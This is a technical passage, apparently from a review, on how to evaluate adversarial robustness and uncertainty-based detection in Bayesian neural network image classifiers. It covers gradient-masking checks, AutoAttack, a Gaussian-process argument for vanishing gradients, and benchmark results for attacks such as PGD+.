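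Feng and colleagues report that the accompanying code also applies softmax twice and averages gradients during attacks. They say these errors produced a robust accuracy of 40% for HMC on FashionMNIST at a radius of 0.1, and that a corrected attack would give around 6%. They mention this briefly in an appendix, without giving a table, the number of steps or the spread between runs. They do not make clear whether they repeated the test on Wicker and colleagues' network. The HMC network in their own benchmark had an accuracy of 6.73% on the same dataset at the same radius, so the 6% may be an estimate based on that result. It is therefore weaker evidence than the figures for the other two methods.

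The faults also do not affect certified results, because a certificate does not depend on an attack. If a network had a certified accuracy of 20%, for instance, repairing the attack could not lower its measured accuracy below 20% on the same images, provided the proof covers the same prediction rule and radius.

### Results that nobody can audit

Feng and colleagues aimed to examine every paper that claimed robustness for BNNs, had public code and had not already been refuted. Two other studies did not release their code. Uchendu and colleagues (2021) reported a marginal improvement for variational networks over deterministic ones, and Pang and colleagues (2021) reported surprising robustness for two kinds of variational network. The corrected benchmark broke networks trained by a similar method, which makes the stronger claim doubtful, but without the code nobody can check whether either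 study's attack had one of the faults above.

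## Telling a robust model from a failed attack

Even with the right loss and correct code, an attack sometimes doesn't change the model's labels for most images. The model may be robust, or its gradients may be a poor guide to adversarial inputs that do exist, which researchers call gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree, so it is useful to ask how poorly the gradients guide an attack.

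*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes three causes of obfuscated gradients. Gradients are shattered if part of the model has no derivative or is numerically unstable. They are random if the model's weights or inputs change at random. They can vanish or explode if the chain of computation is very long. BNNs can show versions of all three, because saturated logits underflow, each draw of weights has its own gradient, and the gradients of different draws can cancel.

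Gradient masking is common and often accidental. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner circumvented seven of nine defences that one leading conference had accepted that year. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong masking even in fully differentiable models, which have no component, such as image compression, that would obviously cause it.

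The following checks are ordered roughly from least to most effort. Each can expose a failed attack, but none can prove that a model is robust.

### Size and accuracy of the gradient

The evaluator should log the gradient's norm and the share of exact zeros at every step. Exact zeros point to a numerical fault. A tiny but nonzero gradient is harder to interpret because, as Bortolussi and colleagues point out, an attack that uses only the gradient's sign can still follow it.

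A more informative test is whether the gradient $g$ predicts the change in the loss. If every pixel moves by a small amount $h$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, the loss should rise by about $h\,\|g\|_1$. With $\|g\|_1=2$ and $h=0.001$, the expected rise is 0.002. If the measured rise is much smaller, the evaluator can repeat the test with a smaller $h$. If the prediction then becomes accurate, the loss curves sharply and the attack needs smaller steps. If it stays wrong, the code is probably computing the wrong gradient. The evaluator should also measure the rise on posterior samples that were not used to compute the gradient. If the loss rises only on the samples that were used, the attack is following sampling noise.

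A plot of the loss around one image can show the same problems. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that proposed spectral regularisation, made such plots in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They computed the loss on a grid spanned by one direction that led to an adversarial input and a random direction at right angles to it. The randomised model's loss surface was covered in spikes. Fixing the randomness made it much smoother. Averaging over many draws also revealed a more stable shape, although small spikes remained.

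### Larger radii, more steps and more starting points

If the radius covers the whole pixel range, the attacker can replace any picture with a picture of something else, so accuracy under a working attack must be zero. At half the range, where every picture can become the same grey square, accuracy should be no better than guessing. If accuracy is higher in either case, the attack is failing.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tests classifiers for paper ballots, reports an example of a failed attack. One ResNet-20 classifier kept 16% accuracy against an iterative attack with momentum, even though the attack could use the whole pixel range. This happened when the attack used cross-entropy loss, and the paper attributes it to gradient masking.

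An attack that drives accuracy to zero at a huge radius may still fail at a small one. The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence had severely masked gradients at the standard radius of 8/255, although masking had seemed unlikely because an unbounded attack succeeded and even drew recognisable features of the target class onto a blank image.

Comparing FGSM with PGD takes little extra work. PGD can reach every point that FGSM can, so with enough steps it should fool the model on at least as many images. If FGSM does better, PGD is failing. On another of the ballot classifiers, FGSM reached zero accuracy at the full pixel range, but none of the iterative attacks did. A very small gap between the two attacks is weaker evidence of failure, since one step is enough on a nearly linear model. The gap is usually large on undefended networks, as in the CIFAR-10 results of Feng and colleagues.

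The evaluator should then keep increasing the number of steps and starting points until accuracy stops falling. If each random start has a 20% chance of leading to an adversarial input for a certain image, five starts have a 67% chance of finding one, and twenty have a 99% chance. Default settings are often far too low. In adversarial-attacks-pytorch, a popular library, the automatic version of PGD takes 10 steps from one starting point and computes each gradient from a single random draw.

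### Transfer from a simpler model

If a direct attack fails, the attacker can attack an easier target and test the result on the real model. For a BNN, the easier target might be one posterior sample, a few fixed samples or the network with dropout switched off. Feng and colleagues switched off dropout in Smith and Gal's model for telling cats from dogs, because the dropout model's gradients shrank during a 40-step PGD attack. They first attacked the network without dropout, then started a second attack from the resulting images, this time aimed at the BNN's uncertainty. The BNN's accuracy fell to 2%.

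A transfer attack that does better than the direct attack is evidence of masking, because the direct attacker has full access to the model and could have found the same perturbation.

Attacks on single posterior samples can also help explain why a direct attack fails. For each attack, the evaluator records how often it fools the sampled network it targeted and how often it fools the full BNN.

| Fools the targeted network | Fools the averaged prediction | Likely explanation |
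|---|---|---|
| Rarely | Rarely | A numerical fault, since single networks normally fail at standard radii |
| Nearly always | Often | The networks share weaknesses, and the direct attack is missing them |
| Nearly always | Rarely | The networks have different weaknesses, and averaging may help at this radius |

The third result still needs a joint attack on all the networks, because one perturbation may exploit several different weaknesses at once.

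*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* gives some reason to expect the second result. It reports that ordinary PGD, with no averaging over draws, was extremely effective against randomly chosen members of an ensemble. It attributes this to the members' shared architecture, which let the same perturbations fool all of them. Posterior samples of a BNN also share an architecture. However, a more diverse randomised ensemble in the same experiments resisted PGD without averaging.

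### Search without gradients

Gradient-free attacks use only the model's outputs. One kind, zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), estimates the gradient from small changes to the input. For pixel $i$, with $e_i$ a change to that pixel alone,

$$\hat g_i=\frac{L(x+h\,e_i)-L(x-h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

A full estimate for an MNIST image takes 1,568 queries, and a BNN must average many networks to answer each one.

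ZOO helps when a model has no usable derivative. It helps much less when the true gradient is small, because it estimates the same quantity as the white-box attack. Like that attack, it can also fail numerically. If the logits are so large that the computed loss is exactly zero at both query points, the estimated slope is zero too. Drawing fresh posterior samples for each query also adds noise. If each loss value has a random error of 0.01 and $h=0.001$, the estimated slope has an error of about 7, so the evaluator should use the same samples for both queries.

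Other gradient-free attacks avoid estimating a slope. A genetic algorithm starts with a set of random perturbations, keeps those that raise the loss most, combines them, alters some at random and repeats, so it can get past flat regions of the loss. If it fools the classifier on images where a white-box gradient attack cannot, the gradient attack has failed, because a white-box attacker has strictly more information and should do at least as well.

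### AutoAttack and its version for randomised models

In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes. One of these maximises cross-entropy, and the other a "difference of logits ratio", which in its untargeted form is

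$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{k\ne y}z_k}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Dividing all the logits by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so large logits do not make it saturate. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches without gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein combine them because one attack can fail dramatically on a classifier where another works, and because attacks with similar overall success often succeed on different images.

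The standard version suits a BNN that stores its posterior samples, because the same image always gets the same prediction. For a BNN that draws fresh samples, the package has a version called `rand`. By default, it runs only the two PGD-style attacks and averages 20 gradients at each step.

That default does not match a BNN's prediction rule. If each call to the model returns the output of one sampled network, averaging the gradients attacks the average loss. The evaluator should instead wrap the BNN so that each call draws several networks and returns the logarithm of their mean probabilities. This targets the averaged prediction and avoids a double softmax. Since 2021, AutoAttack has automatically checked for cases that the standard version may not suit, according to a copy of the project's documentation on ecosyste.ms. An evaluator should read any warnings from these checks before accepting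 the result.

Another weakness of AutoAttack is that it judges each candidate perturbation by a single evaluation. If a model's predictions are random, one that is correct by chance can make AutoAttack discard a good perturbation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note this problem in *AutoAttackFix*, the code for their work on purifying images with diffusion models. They evaluated each candidate 20 times and kept the one with the lowest accuracy, which raised the attack's success rate by up to 10 percentage points. This change would probably help less against a BNN that averages 100 samples, because its predictions vary less.

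Feng and colleagues recommend AutoAttack for cases where PGD fails, which did not arise in their own benchmark.

### A defence that passed AutoAttack

Like a BNN, the defence in "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" combines many predictions and uses randomness. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and stacks them into one input. Small classifiers attached to different layers of the network then produce logits, which the defence combines with a rule called CrossMax. The original paper claimed 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, without adversarial training.

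CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's other scores. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest score any layer gives that class. The output for a class is the third-highest of the resulting scores, so it depends directly on the score from one layer. A tiny change to the image can switch which layer that is, and the gradient then changes abruptly.

Before building a stronger attack, Zhang and colleagues tested the original one on a problem with a known answer. They replaced the model's final layer and retrained it so that every test input had an adversarial input nearby. A sound attack should have found nearly all of these, but the original found them for only 60% of inputs. An evaluator can use the same kind of test on a BNN.

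They repaired the attack mainly by computing it with a plain mean instead of CrossMax, then transferring the resulting images to the real defence. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images at a radius of 8/255 as they added each improvement to the attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the version with a plain mean, then transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% |
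| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more draws, tuned steps and a margin-type loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Plain PGD with many steps already did better than AutoAttack, and the transfer attack produced the largest single improvement on CIFAR-10. The masking came from the randomness and CrossMax, while averaging the logits made the model easier to attack. The case is therefore a warning about BNNs that combine their samples by voting or taking a median. It does not show that the ordinary posterior predictive mean masks gradients.

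In an earlier version of the evaluation, the attack also ran in several stages and wrongly measured the perturbation limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so some perturbations were ten times too large. The creator of the defence found the error. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images to disk and scoring them with a separate script that uses the original model and data. The script can also check that every image is within the perturbation limit.

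### When theory predicts small gradients

In all these checks, a vanishing gradient is a warning sign. But for BNNs, there is a mathematical argument that some gradients should vanish even when nothing is wrong. Carbone and colleagues conjectured this for very wide networks, and Bortolussi and colleagues proved a version of it (journal edition 2025).

The proof uses Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$. If a BNN has independent Gaussian priors on its weights, its prior distribution over functions approaches a Gaussian process as its hidden layers become infinitely wide.

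Let $z$ be such a function with prior mean zero, and suppose that all the data lie on a linear subspace $\mathcal M$ of the input space, such as a flat plane through the origin in three dimensions. The theorem covers kernels that depend on the inputs only through their dot product, or through sums of powers of their coordinate differences. For every point $x$ on $\mathcal M$, it states that

$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla_x^{\perp}z(x)\mid D\big]=0$$

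where $\nabla_x^{\perp}$ is the part of the gradient at right angles to $\mathcal M$. A corollary extends this to infinitely wide BNNs, and the result holds for any number of training points. A second theorem covers classification with two classes.

The proof is short. After training, the mean of the process is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the training points, $m(x)=\sum_i c_i\,k(x,x_i)$. For a kernel of the form $g(x\cdot x_i)$, the slope of the mean in a direction $v$ is

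$$\sum_i c_i\,g'(x\cdot x_i)\,(v\cdot x_i)$$

If $v$ is at right angles to the subspace, then $v\cdot x_i=0$ for every training point, so each term is zero. The kernel of a wide fully connected BNN also depends on the length of $x$. For $x$ on the subspace, moving along $v$ does not change that length to first order, so the slope is still zero.

This result matters because Bortolussi and colleagues place adversarial inputs off the data subspace. If a network fits the data perfectly everywhere on that subspace, its loss is constant there, so any gradient an attacker can use must point away from the subspace. Training a single network does not determine that part of the gradient. The exact posterior gives equal weight to networks with opposite gradients, so these gradients cancel when averaged.

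#### A worked example

Suppose inputs have two coordinates, $t$ and $u$, and all the data lie on the line $u=0$. The training set has one point at $t=1$ with value $+1$ and one at $t=-1$ with value $-1$, with no noise. The model predicts the label from the sign of the mean. With the squared-exponential kernel $k(x,x')=e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2}$, the squared distance splits into a part along the line and a part across it, so

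$$m(t,u)=e^{-u^2/2}\,m(t,0)$$

Moving off the line multiplies the mean by a positive number, which shrinks it but cannot change its sign.

| Input $(t,u)$ | Mean | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.645 | + |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.391 | + |
| (0.5, 2) | 0.087 | + |
| (0.5, 3) | 0.007 | + |
| (−0.1, 0) | −0.140 | − |

At the first point, the gradient of the mean is 1.07 along the line and exactly zero perpendicular to it. The zero doesn't indicate masking, because no perpendicular move of any size changes the label. A move of 0.6 along the line does change it, and the gradient points in that direction.

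Many of the individual functions drawn from the posterior are easy to fool, although their average is not. With this kernel, data on the line provide no information about the slope across it, so that slope still varies between sampled functions, with a Gaussian distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A function with a value of 0.645 and a slope of −1 would reach zero after a move of about 0.65. The slope is also independent of the function's values on the line, so its contribution to the attacker's gradient averages to zero whether the attack uses the average loss or the loss of the averaged prediction.

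#### What does not carry over

The example depends on the kernel. The theorem concerns the slope at points on the subspace, and a function can be flat there yet change sign further away. The function $1-u^2$, for instance, has zero slope at $u=0$ but is negative for $u>1$. An attack that starts from the original image would not move in that direction because the slope is zero, whereas one with a random starting point would. Random starts are therefore essential when an evaluator suspects this kind of cancellation.

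Real classifiers also depart from the theorem's conditions.

| Condition | What changes in practice |
|---|---|
| Infinitely wide network | Cancellation is incomplete, and a sign-based attack can use whatever gradient remains |
| Data on a linear subspace | On a curved surface, nearby training points can lie to one side of the tangent plane and tilt the mean |
| Exact posterior | An approximation may give opposite gradients unequal weight |
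| Test point on the subspace | Camera noise or an earlier attack step moves the input off it |
| Very low loss all along the data | Where loss remains, the gradient along the data still guides an attack |

Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge the first three limits. They expect approximate protection on curved data because, for many kernels, only nearby training points influence a prediction. They measured the effect of width in a small regression problem with data on a line, using networks with one hidden layer. The figures are average gradients over 70 points on the line, and the ranges cover three assumed noise levels.

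| Hidden units | HMC, across the line | Deterministic, across the line | HMC, along the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.056–0.113 | 0.434 | 1.20–1.32 |
| 64 | 0.054–0.070 | 0.261 | 1.20–1.32 |
| 512 | 0.013–0.048 | 0.123 | 1.20–1.33 |

The HMC networks had much smaller gradients across the line, as the theorem predicts. But the gradients did not reach zero, and the deterministic network's gradient also shrank with width. These results support the mechanism in a setting with only two input dimensions, chosen to meet the theorem's assumptions, but they do not show how closely natural images meet them.

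### Later experiments on images

Bortolussi and colleagues then tested, on images, networks with one hidden layer of 512 units. They used a radius of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for FashionMNIST, 50 posterior samples for each gradient, and 15 PGD steps from one starting point. CW is an older attack by Carlini and Wagner. The last three columns give the share of test images on which each attack failed.

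| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, deterministic | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% | 35.8% |
| MNIST, VI | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| FashionMNIST, deterministic | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 43.2% |
| FashionMNIST, VI | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% | 58.8% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% | 65.0% |

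The ranking fits the theory, with HMC ahead of VI and VI ahead of the deterministic network. The results are also more plausible than those in the first version of the paper, since PGD now does at least as much damage as FGSM. But the HMC network on MNIST loses only 1.2 points between FGSM and PGD, compared with 11.5 for VI. This could mean that one step already finds nearly all the adversarial examples, or that further steps have no useful gradient to follow.

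The choice of attack makes it hard to tell whether the model is robust or the attack failed. According to the formulas in the paper, the attack averages the gradients of the sampled networks' separate losses. This is the weaker objective, and its gradient is the quantity that should shrink according to the theory. The attack also takes only fifteen steps from one starting point, which is few for a model with small gradients. The HMC network's clean accuracy on MNIST is 7 points below the deterministic network's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Bayesian averaging.

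As further evidence of cancellation, Bortolussi and colleagues show that the gradient's norm falls as they average over more posterior samples. The norm would fall somewhat even if the gradients did not cancel in the limit. If the true mean gradient is $\mu$ and single draws vary around it with total variance $V$, the expected squared norm of an average over $n$ draws is $\|\mu\|^2+V/n$. With $\|\mu\|=1$ and $V=40$, the typical norm falls from 6.4 for one draw to 1.2 for a hundred, although the mean gradient has not changed and an attacker can use it. A more decisive test is to plot the squared norm against $1/n$ and extend the line to $1/n=0$, where its height estimates $\|\mu\|^2$.

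They also attacked their most accurate networks with ZOO, which was much less effective on BNNs than on deterministic networks. They take this as a sign that the protection extends to some gradient-free attacks. However, ZOO estimates the gradient, so small gradients hinder it too. The ZOO experiments also reuse the attack settings of an earlier comparison, which used different radii for HMC, VI and deterministic training depending on each method's average robustness. The plots therefore do not compare the three methods at a common radius.

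### A stronger search on similar networks

Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2020), two of whom also worked on the theorem, had already tried other gradient-free attacks. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, they trained BNNs with HMC and four approximate methods, then attacked 500 test images from each dataset at the same radii of 0.1 and 0.05. They compared PGD with a genetic algorithm, ZOO and a transfer attack. For the transfer attack, they trained an ordinary network to match the BNN's predicted probabilities and ran gradient attacks on that network.

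On MNIST, HMC networks kept about 95% accuracy under PGD and about the same under ZOO. The transfer attack reduced accuracy considerably more, and the genetic algorithm reduced it the most. Yuan and colleagues report that gradient-free search found adversarial inputs for up to 40% of the images that gradient attacks had failed to break. At that rate, 95% accuracy under PGD would fall to 57%.

This is the warning sign described above, because attacks with less information did better than a white-box attack. It shows that PGD missed adversarial inputs within the radius. The later ZOO results are therefore weak evidence of robustness, since ZOO was no stronger than PGD on these HMC networks.

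The size of the genetic algorithm's advantage over PGD is less certain. PGD took only five steps from one starting point, which Yuan and colleagues justify by the computation needed to average over the posterior. It also followed the average gradient of the separate losses, whereas the genetic algorithm scored each candidate on the BNN's averaged prediction. Part of the genetic algorithm's success may therefore have come from using an objective that matched the BNN's actual output. On FashionMNIST, the genetic algorithm was again strongest against HMC, by up to 30%, but PGD was the best attack on most of the approximate posteriors.

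Bortolussi and colleagues cite this work as evidence that BNNs resist gradient-free attacks. Yuan and colleagues say their HMC networks remained considerably more robust than is commonly reported for deterministic networks. But a genetic algorithm can search only a small part of a 784-dimensional input space, so the accuracy measured under its attack is only another upper bound on robust accuracy.

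Feng and colleagues re-evaluated Carbone and colleagues' earlier networks, not the 512-unit networks in the table above. The 512-unit networks are small enough for a much stronger test. The HMC run produced 250 posterior samples, and an attacker could use all of them at every step to compute the exact gradient of the averaged prediction. The attack should run for hundreds of steps from many random starting points and from the images that the genetic algorithm and the transfer attack produce. If the MNIST network still kept about 86% accuracy at a radius of 0.1, cancellation would be a credible explanation. The test would also need a deterministic network with the same clean accuracy for comparison.

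## Attacking uncertainty estimates and rejection rules

A classifier that can refuse to answer is harder to attack, because an image just across the border between two classes has high entropy and will be rejected even though its label has changed. Suppose a two-class model classifies an image correctly with a margin of 3 between its logits, which gives an entropy of 0.19. An attack changes the label once it pushes the margin below 0, but at −0.2 the entropy is 0.69, almost the maximum. The wrong answer is not as confident as the original right one until the margin reaches −3. If the margin falls at a steady rate, the attacker must go twice as far to get past the rejection rule as to change the label.

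An evaluator who measures only how often attacks change the label learns little about a system with a rejection rule. The evaluation also needs attacks on the uncertainty estimates.

### Average selective accuracy

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold. To compare models without choosing one threshold, Feng and colleagues rank the test inputs by total uncertainty, reject the most uncertain share $r$ and compute the accuracy on the rest. Average selective accuracy (ASA) is the mean of these accuracies as $r$ goes from 0% to 99% in steps of 1%.

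Their tests of attack detection mix equal numbers of clean and attacked images. If the model gets every clean image right and every attacked image wrong, a perfect detector rejects all the attacked images before any clean ones, and the worst possible detector does the reverse.

| Share rejected | Perfect detector | Random rejection | Worst detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
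| 50% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 75% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Up to a rejection rate of one half, the perfect detector's accuracy is $0.5/(1-r)$ and the worst detector's is $(0.5-r)/(1-r)$. The areas under the two curves are the bounds on ASA:

$$\int_0^{0.5}\frac{0.5}{1-r}\,dr+0.5=0.5+0.5\ln 2=84.7\%\qquad\quad\int_0^{0.5}\frac{0.5-r}{1-r}\,dr=0.5-0.5\ln 2=15.3\%$$

Feng and colleagues instead give bounds of 87.5% and 12.5%. They assume that accuracy changes linearly as the rejection rate rises from 0% to 50%, which would give a perfect detector 75% accuracy at a 25% rejection rate. The actual accuracy is 67%, because each rejection also reduces the number of answers used to compute accuracy. With their grid of 100 rejection rates, the exact bounds are 84.4% and 15.6%.

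These bounds hold only if half of all answers are wrong. If the model answers a share $c$ of the whole mixture correctly, the same calculation gives

$$c+(1-c)\ln(1-c)\;\le\;\text{ASA}\;\le\;c-c\ln c$$

and random rejection gives an ASA of $c$. A weak attack that leaves many labels unchanged therefore raises ASA even if the detector is useless. ASA is easiest to interpret alongside the accuracy before any rejection.

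### The cats-and-dogs experiment

Methods for detecting adversarial inputs had a poor record even before researchers tried using large Bayesian models. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods and found that many missed adversarial inputs even when the attacker did not know which defence was in use. Smith and Gal regarded one of the ten, which used dropout uncertainty, as a partial exception, and set out to show that the right measure of uncertainty could detect attacks on realistic photographs.

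Their model was a ResNet-50, a deep image classifier trained on ImageNet, with a new final layer for telling cats from dogs. They applied dropout only immediately before that layer, so the convolutional layers were deterministic. For each prediction they averaged 20 forward passes. They tested how well the detector separated adversarial images from a control group of clean photographs and photographs with random noise added. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the model is more uncertain about a random adversarial image than about a random control image, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives their results at a radius of 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale. BIM is an iterative attack similar to PGD, and MIM adds momentum to the steps.

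| Attack | Labels changed | AUC, total entropy | AUC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient attack | 54.7% | 0.480 | 0.529 |
| BIM | 91.7% | 0.069 | 0.708 |
| MIM | 90.7% | 0.053 | 0.661 |

Smith and Gal concluded that only mutual information was useful for detection. They took the results as evidence that better uncertainty estimates would make models harder to fool, but did not present dropout as a convincing defence, since the attacks still succeeded.

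In the table, adversarial images made with BIM had lower entropy than the controls in 93% of comparisons, yet usually had higher mutual information. Since mutual information cannot exceed entropy, many control images must have had high entropy but almost no disagreement between the sampled networks. This is strange for ordinary photographs with a little noise, so the results may be unreliable.

Feng and colleagues found the cause in the code that made the noisy images. The pixel values ran up to 255, but the code clipped them to between 0 and 1, which removed most of the picture and made all the noisy images look much alike. The sampled networks therefore agreed about them, and the model accepted them while rejecting both the clean and the adversarial images. If half the control images were noisy and all of them had lower mutual information than the adversarial images, an overall AUC of 0.708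 would imply an AUC of only 0.416 against clean photographs, which is worse than chance.

The code also had two faults described earlier, a double softmax and normalisation layers left in training mode. These faults interacted, and when Feng and colleagues corrected only the normalisation, the clipped images inflated the detector's score even more. An evaluator who fixed one bug and saw the score rise might have stopped looking for others.

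With all three faults corrected, selective accuracy stayed flat or fell as the model rejected more images. Detection was no better than random, and mutual information had no advantage over total entropy. A ten-step attack on the label alone was enough to produce these results. The stronger attack described earlier, which started from images that fooled the network without dropout, also defeated the detector.

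Feng and colleagues do not report a corrected AUC to compare with 0.708. Their selective accuracy curves still show whether the detector is useful in practice, because a useful detector would have raised accuracy as it rejected more images.

### PGD+, an attack on the label and the entropy

For their own benchmark, Feng and colleagues designed a two-stage attack called PGD+. It first changes the label, then makes the model confident.

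```
y_hat = label the BNN gives to the original image x

repeat 40 times:                       # stage 1: label
    p_bar = mean softmax of 10 posterior samples at x + delta
    take a signed step that raises -log(p_bar[y_hat])
    clip delta to [-eps, eps] and x + delta to [0, 1]

repeat 40 times:                       # stage 2: uncertainty
    p_bar = mean softmax of 10 posterior samples at x + delta
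    take a signed step that lowers the entropy of p_bar
    clip exactly as in stage 1
```

Both stages measure the perturbation from the original image, so the total change stays within the permitted radius.

The attack uses the model's predicted label, so the attacker doesn't need to know the true one. But if the model misclassifies the original image, the first stage pushes the image away from a wrong label and may correct the error. An evaluator who has the true labels can use them instead.

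Lowering the entropy usually favors the class that already has the highest predicted probability, so the second stage tends to preserve the wrong label, but the objective does not guarantee this. A simple safeguard is to keep the lowest-entropy misclassified point that the attack visits.

Feng and colleagues also tried 80 steps against the label alone and 80 steps against a weighted sum of the two objectives, and found PGD+ stronger than either. The table gives ASA at the standard radii, with small convolutional networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The "clean" column uses only unaltered images, the "noisy" column uses half clean and half randomly perturbed images, and the last three use half clean and half attacked images.

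| Dataset and method | Clean | Noisy | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 99.98% | 99.95% | 86.67% | 63.16% | 60.16% |
| MNIST, MCD | 99.99% | 99.97% | 83.33% | 24.58% | 27.33% |
| MNIST, PSVI | 99.98% | 99.98% | 74.98% | 35.28% | 20.28% |
| MNIST, FSVI | 99.98% | 98.84% | 88.53% | 38.79% | 17.52% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 98.99% | 98.76% | 76.22% | 47.73% | 41.30% |
| FashionMNIST, MCD | 99.18% | 99.07% | 75.31% | 31.92% | 28.89% |
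| FashionMNIST, PSVI | 98.98% | 98.86% | 62.03% | 30.68% | 24.92% |
| FashionMNIST, FSVI | 98.58% | 97.93% | 69.59% | 30.94% | 24.17% |
| CIFAR-10, MCD | 99.37% | 99.35% | 76.97% | 22.85% | 19.73% |
| CIFAR-10, PSVI | 99.40% | 99.36% | 82.38% | 19.78% | 19.89% |
| CIFAR-10, FSVI | 99.06% | 99.04% | 85.16% | 20.82% | 20.09% |

Under FGSM, the rejection rule seems to work. The HMC network on MNIST classified 99% of clean images and 21% of attacked ones correctly. The rule achieved an ASA of 87%, compared with about 60% for random rejection and 91% for a perfect detector. FGSM's single step is often enough to change the predicted class, but it tends to stop where entropy is still high.

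PGD removes this protection even though it doesn't target uncertainty. It keeps raising the loss, which pushes the image deep into the wrong class. ASA fell below 50% for every model except the HMC network on MNIST, which means that rejecting uncertain inputs tended to remove clean images and keep attacked ones.

The second stage of PGD+ usually lowers ASA further, most clearly for PSVI and FSVI on MNIST. But for MCD on MNIST, PGD+ gave a higher ASA than PGD, so an evaluator should run both.

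#### The HMC network on MNIST

On MNIST, HMC's ASA under PGD+ was 60.16%, about 10 points above random rejection, which contradicts Feng and colleagues' summary of these results that all methods fail and come close to the minimum. Correct labels that survived the attack do not explain the difference, because PGD had reduced the network's accuracy to 0.57%. Its uncertainty still carried some information about which answers were wrong. The average negative log-likelihood of its accepted answers, which grows when a model is confidently wrong, was 4.5 under PGD+, compared with at least 10 for the other three methods.

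This is the benchmark's best result for exact Bayesian inference, but an ASA of 60% is less than a third of the way from random rejection to perfect detection, and the same method reached only 41% on FashionMNIST. The attack may also have been too weak. It used only 10 posterior samples per step, while an attacker could use the whole stored set and take many more steps. Until someone tries that stronger attack, 60.16% is only an upper bound on the network's worst-case ASA.

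The CIFAR-10 figures do not support Feng and colleagues' claim that, among the ResNet-18 models, FSVI withstands strong attacks on selective prediction better than PSVI and MCD. Under PGD+, the three methods scored within 0.4 points of each other, no more than the variation between runs for PSVI. MCD scored highest under PGD.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Researchers more often use a BNN's uncertainty to recognise inputs of a kind it has never seen, such as a letter shown to a digit classifier. Feng and colleagues call this semantic shift detection, and believe they were the first to attack it in BNNs. Their test mixed images from the model's own dataset with an equal number from another: FashionMNIST for the MNIST models, MNIST for the FashionMNIST models, and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, for CIFAR-10. Any label the model gives an unfamiliar image counts as wrong, so the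 attacker does not need to change it. The attack altered only the unfamiliar images and tried only to lower their entropy.

| Dataset and method | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 83.92% | 61.02% | 47.16% |
| MNIST, MCD | 83.88% | 55.22% | 20.01% |
| MNIST, PSVI | 83.92% | 48.21% | 18.03% |
| MNIST, FSVI | 84.10% | 60.00% | 15.45% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 77.57% | 61.90% | 45.14% |
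| FashionMNIST, MCD | 77.14% | 40.52% | 21.40% |
| FashionMNIST, PSVI | 75.26% | 46.54% | 16.81% |
| FashionMNIST, FSVI | 76.75% | 28.94% | 15.15% |
| CIFAR-10, MCD | 77.51% | 75.31% | 15.31% |
| CIFAR-10, PSVI | 79.16% | 72.97% | 15.33% |
| CIFAR-10, FSVI | 80.54% | 78.15% | 15.24% |

The highest and lowest scores match the derived bounds, not the straight-line ones. Without an attack, the best scores are just above 84%, which is nearly perfect detection. Under PGD, all three CIFAR-10 models score about 15.3%, so the attack reversed the ranking almost completely. That is almost the lowest possible score, even though the published minimum is 12.5%.

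On CIFAR-10, one step of FGSM lowered ASA by only 2 to 6 points, while 40 steps of PGD reduced it to the minimum. An evaluator who tested the detector only with FGSM would have called it robust. HMC was again the most robust, but at 47% and 45% it was slightly worse than random rejection.

The harm depends on the rejection rule. A system that rejects a fixed share of inputs will reject valid images instead of unfamiliar ones. A system with a fixed threshold still classifies valid images, but it also confidently classifies unfamiliar ones.

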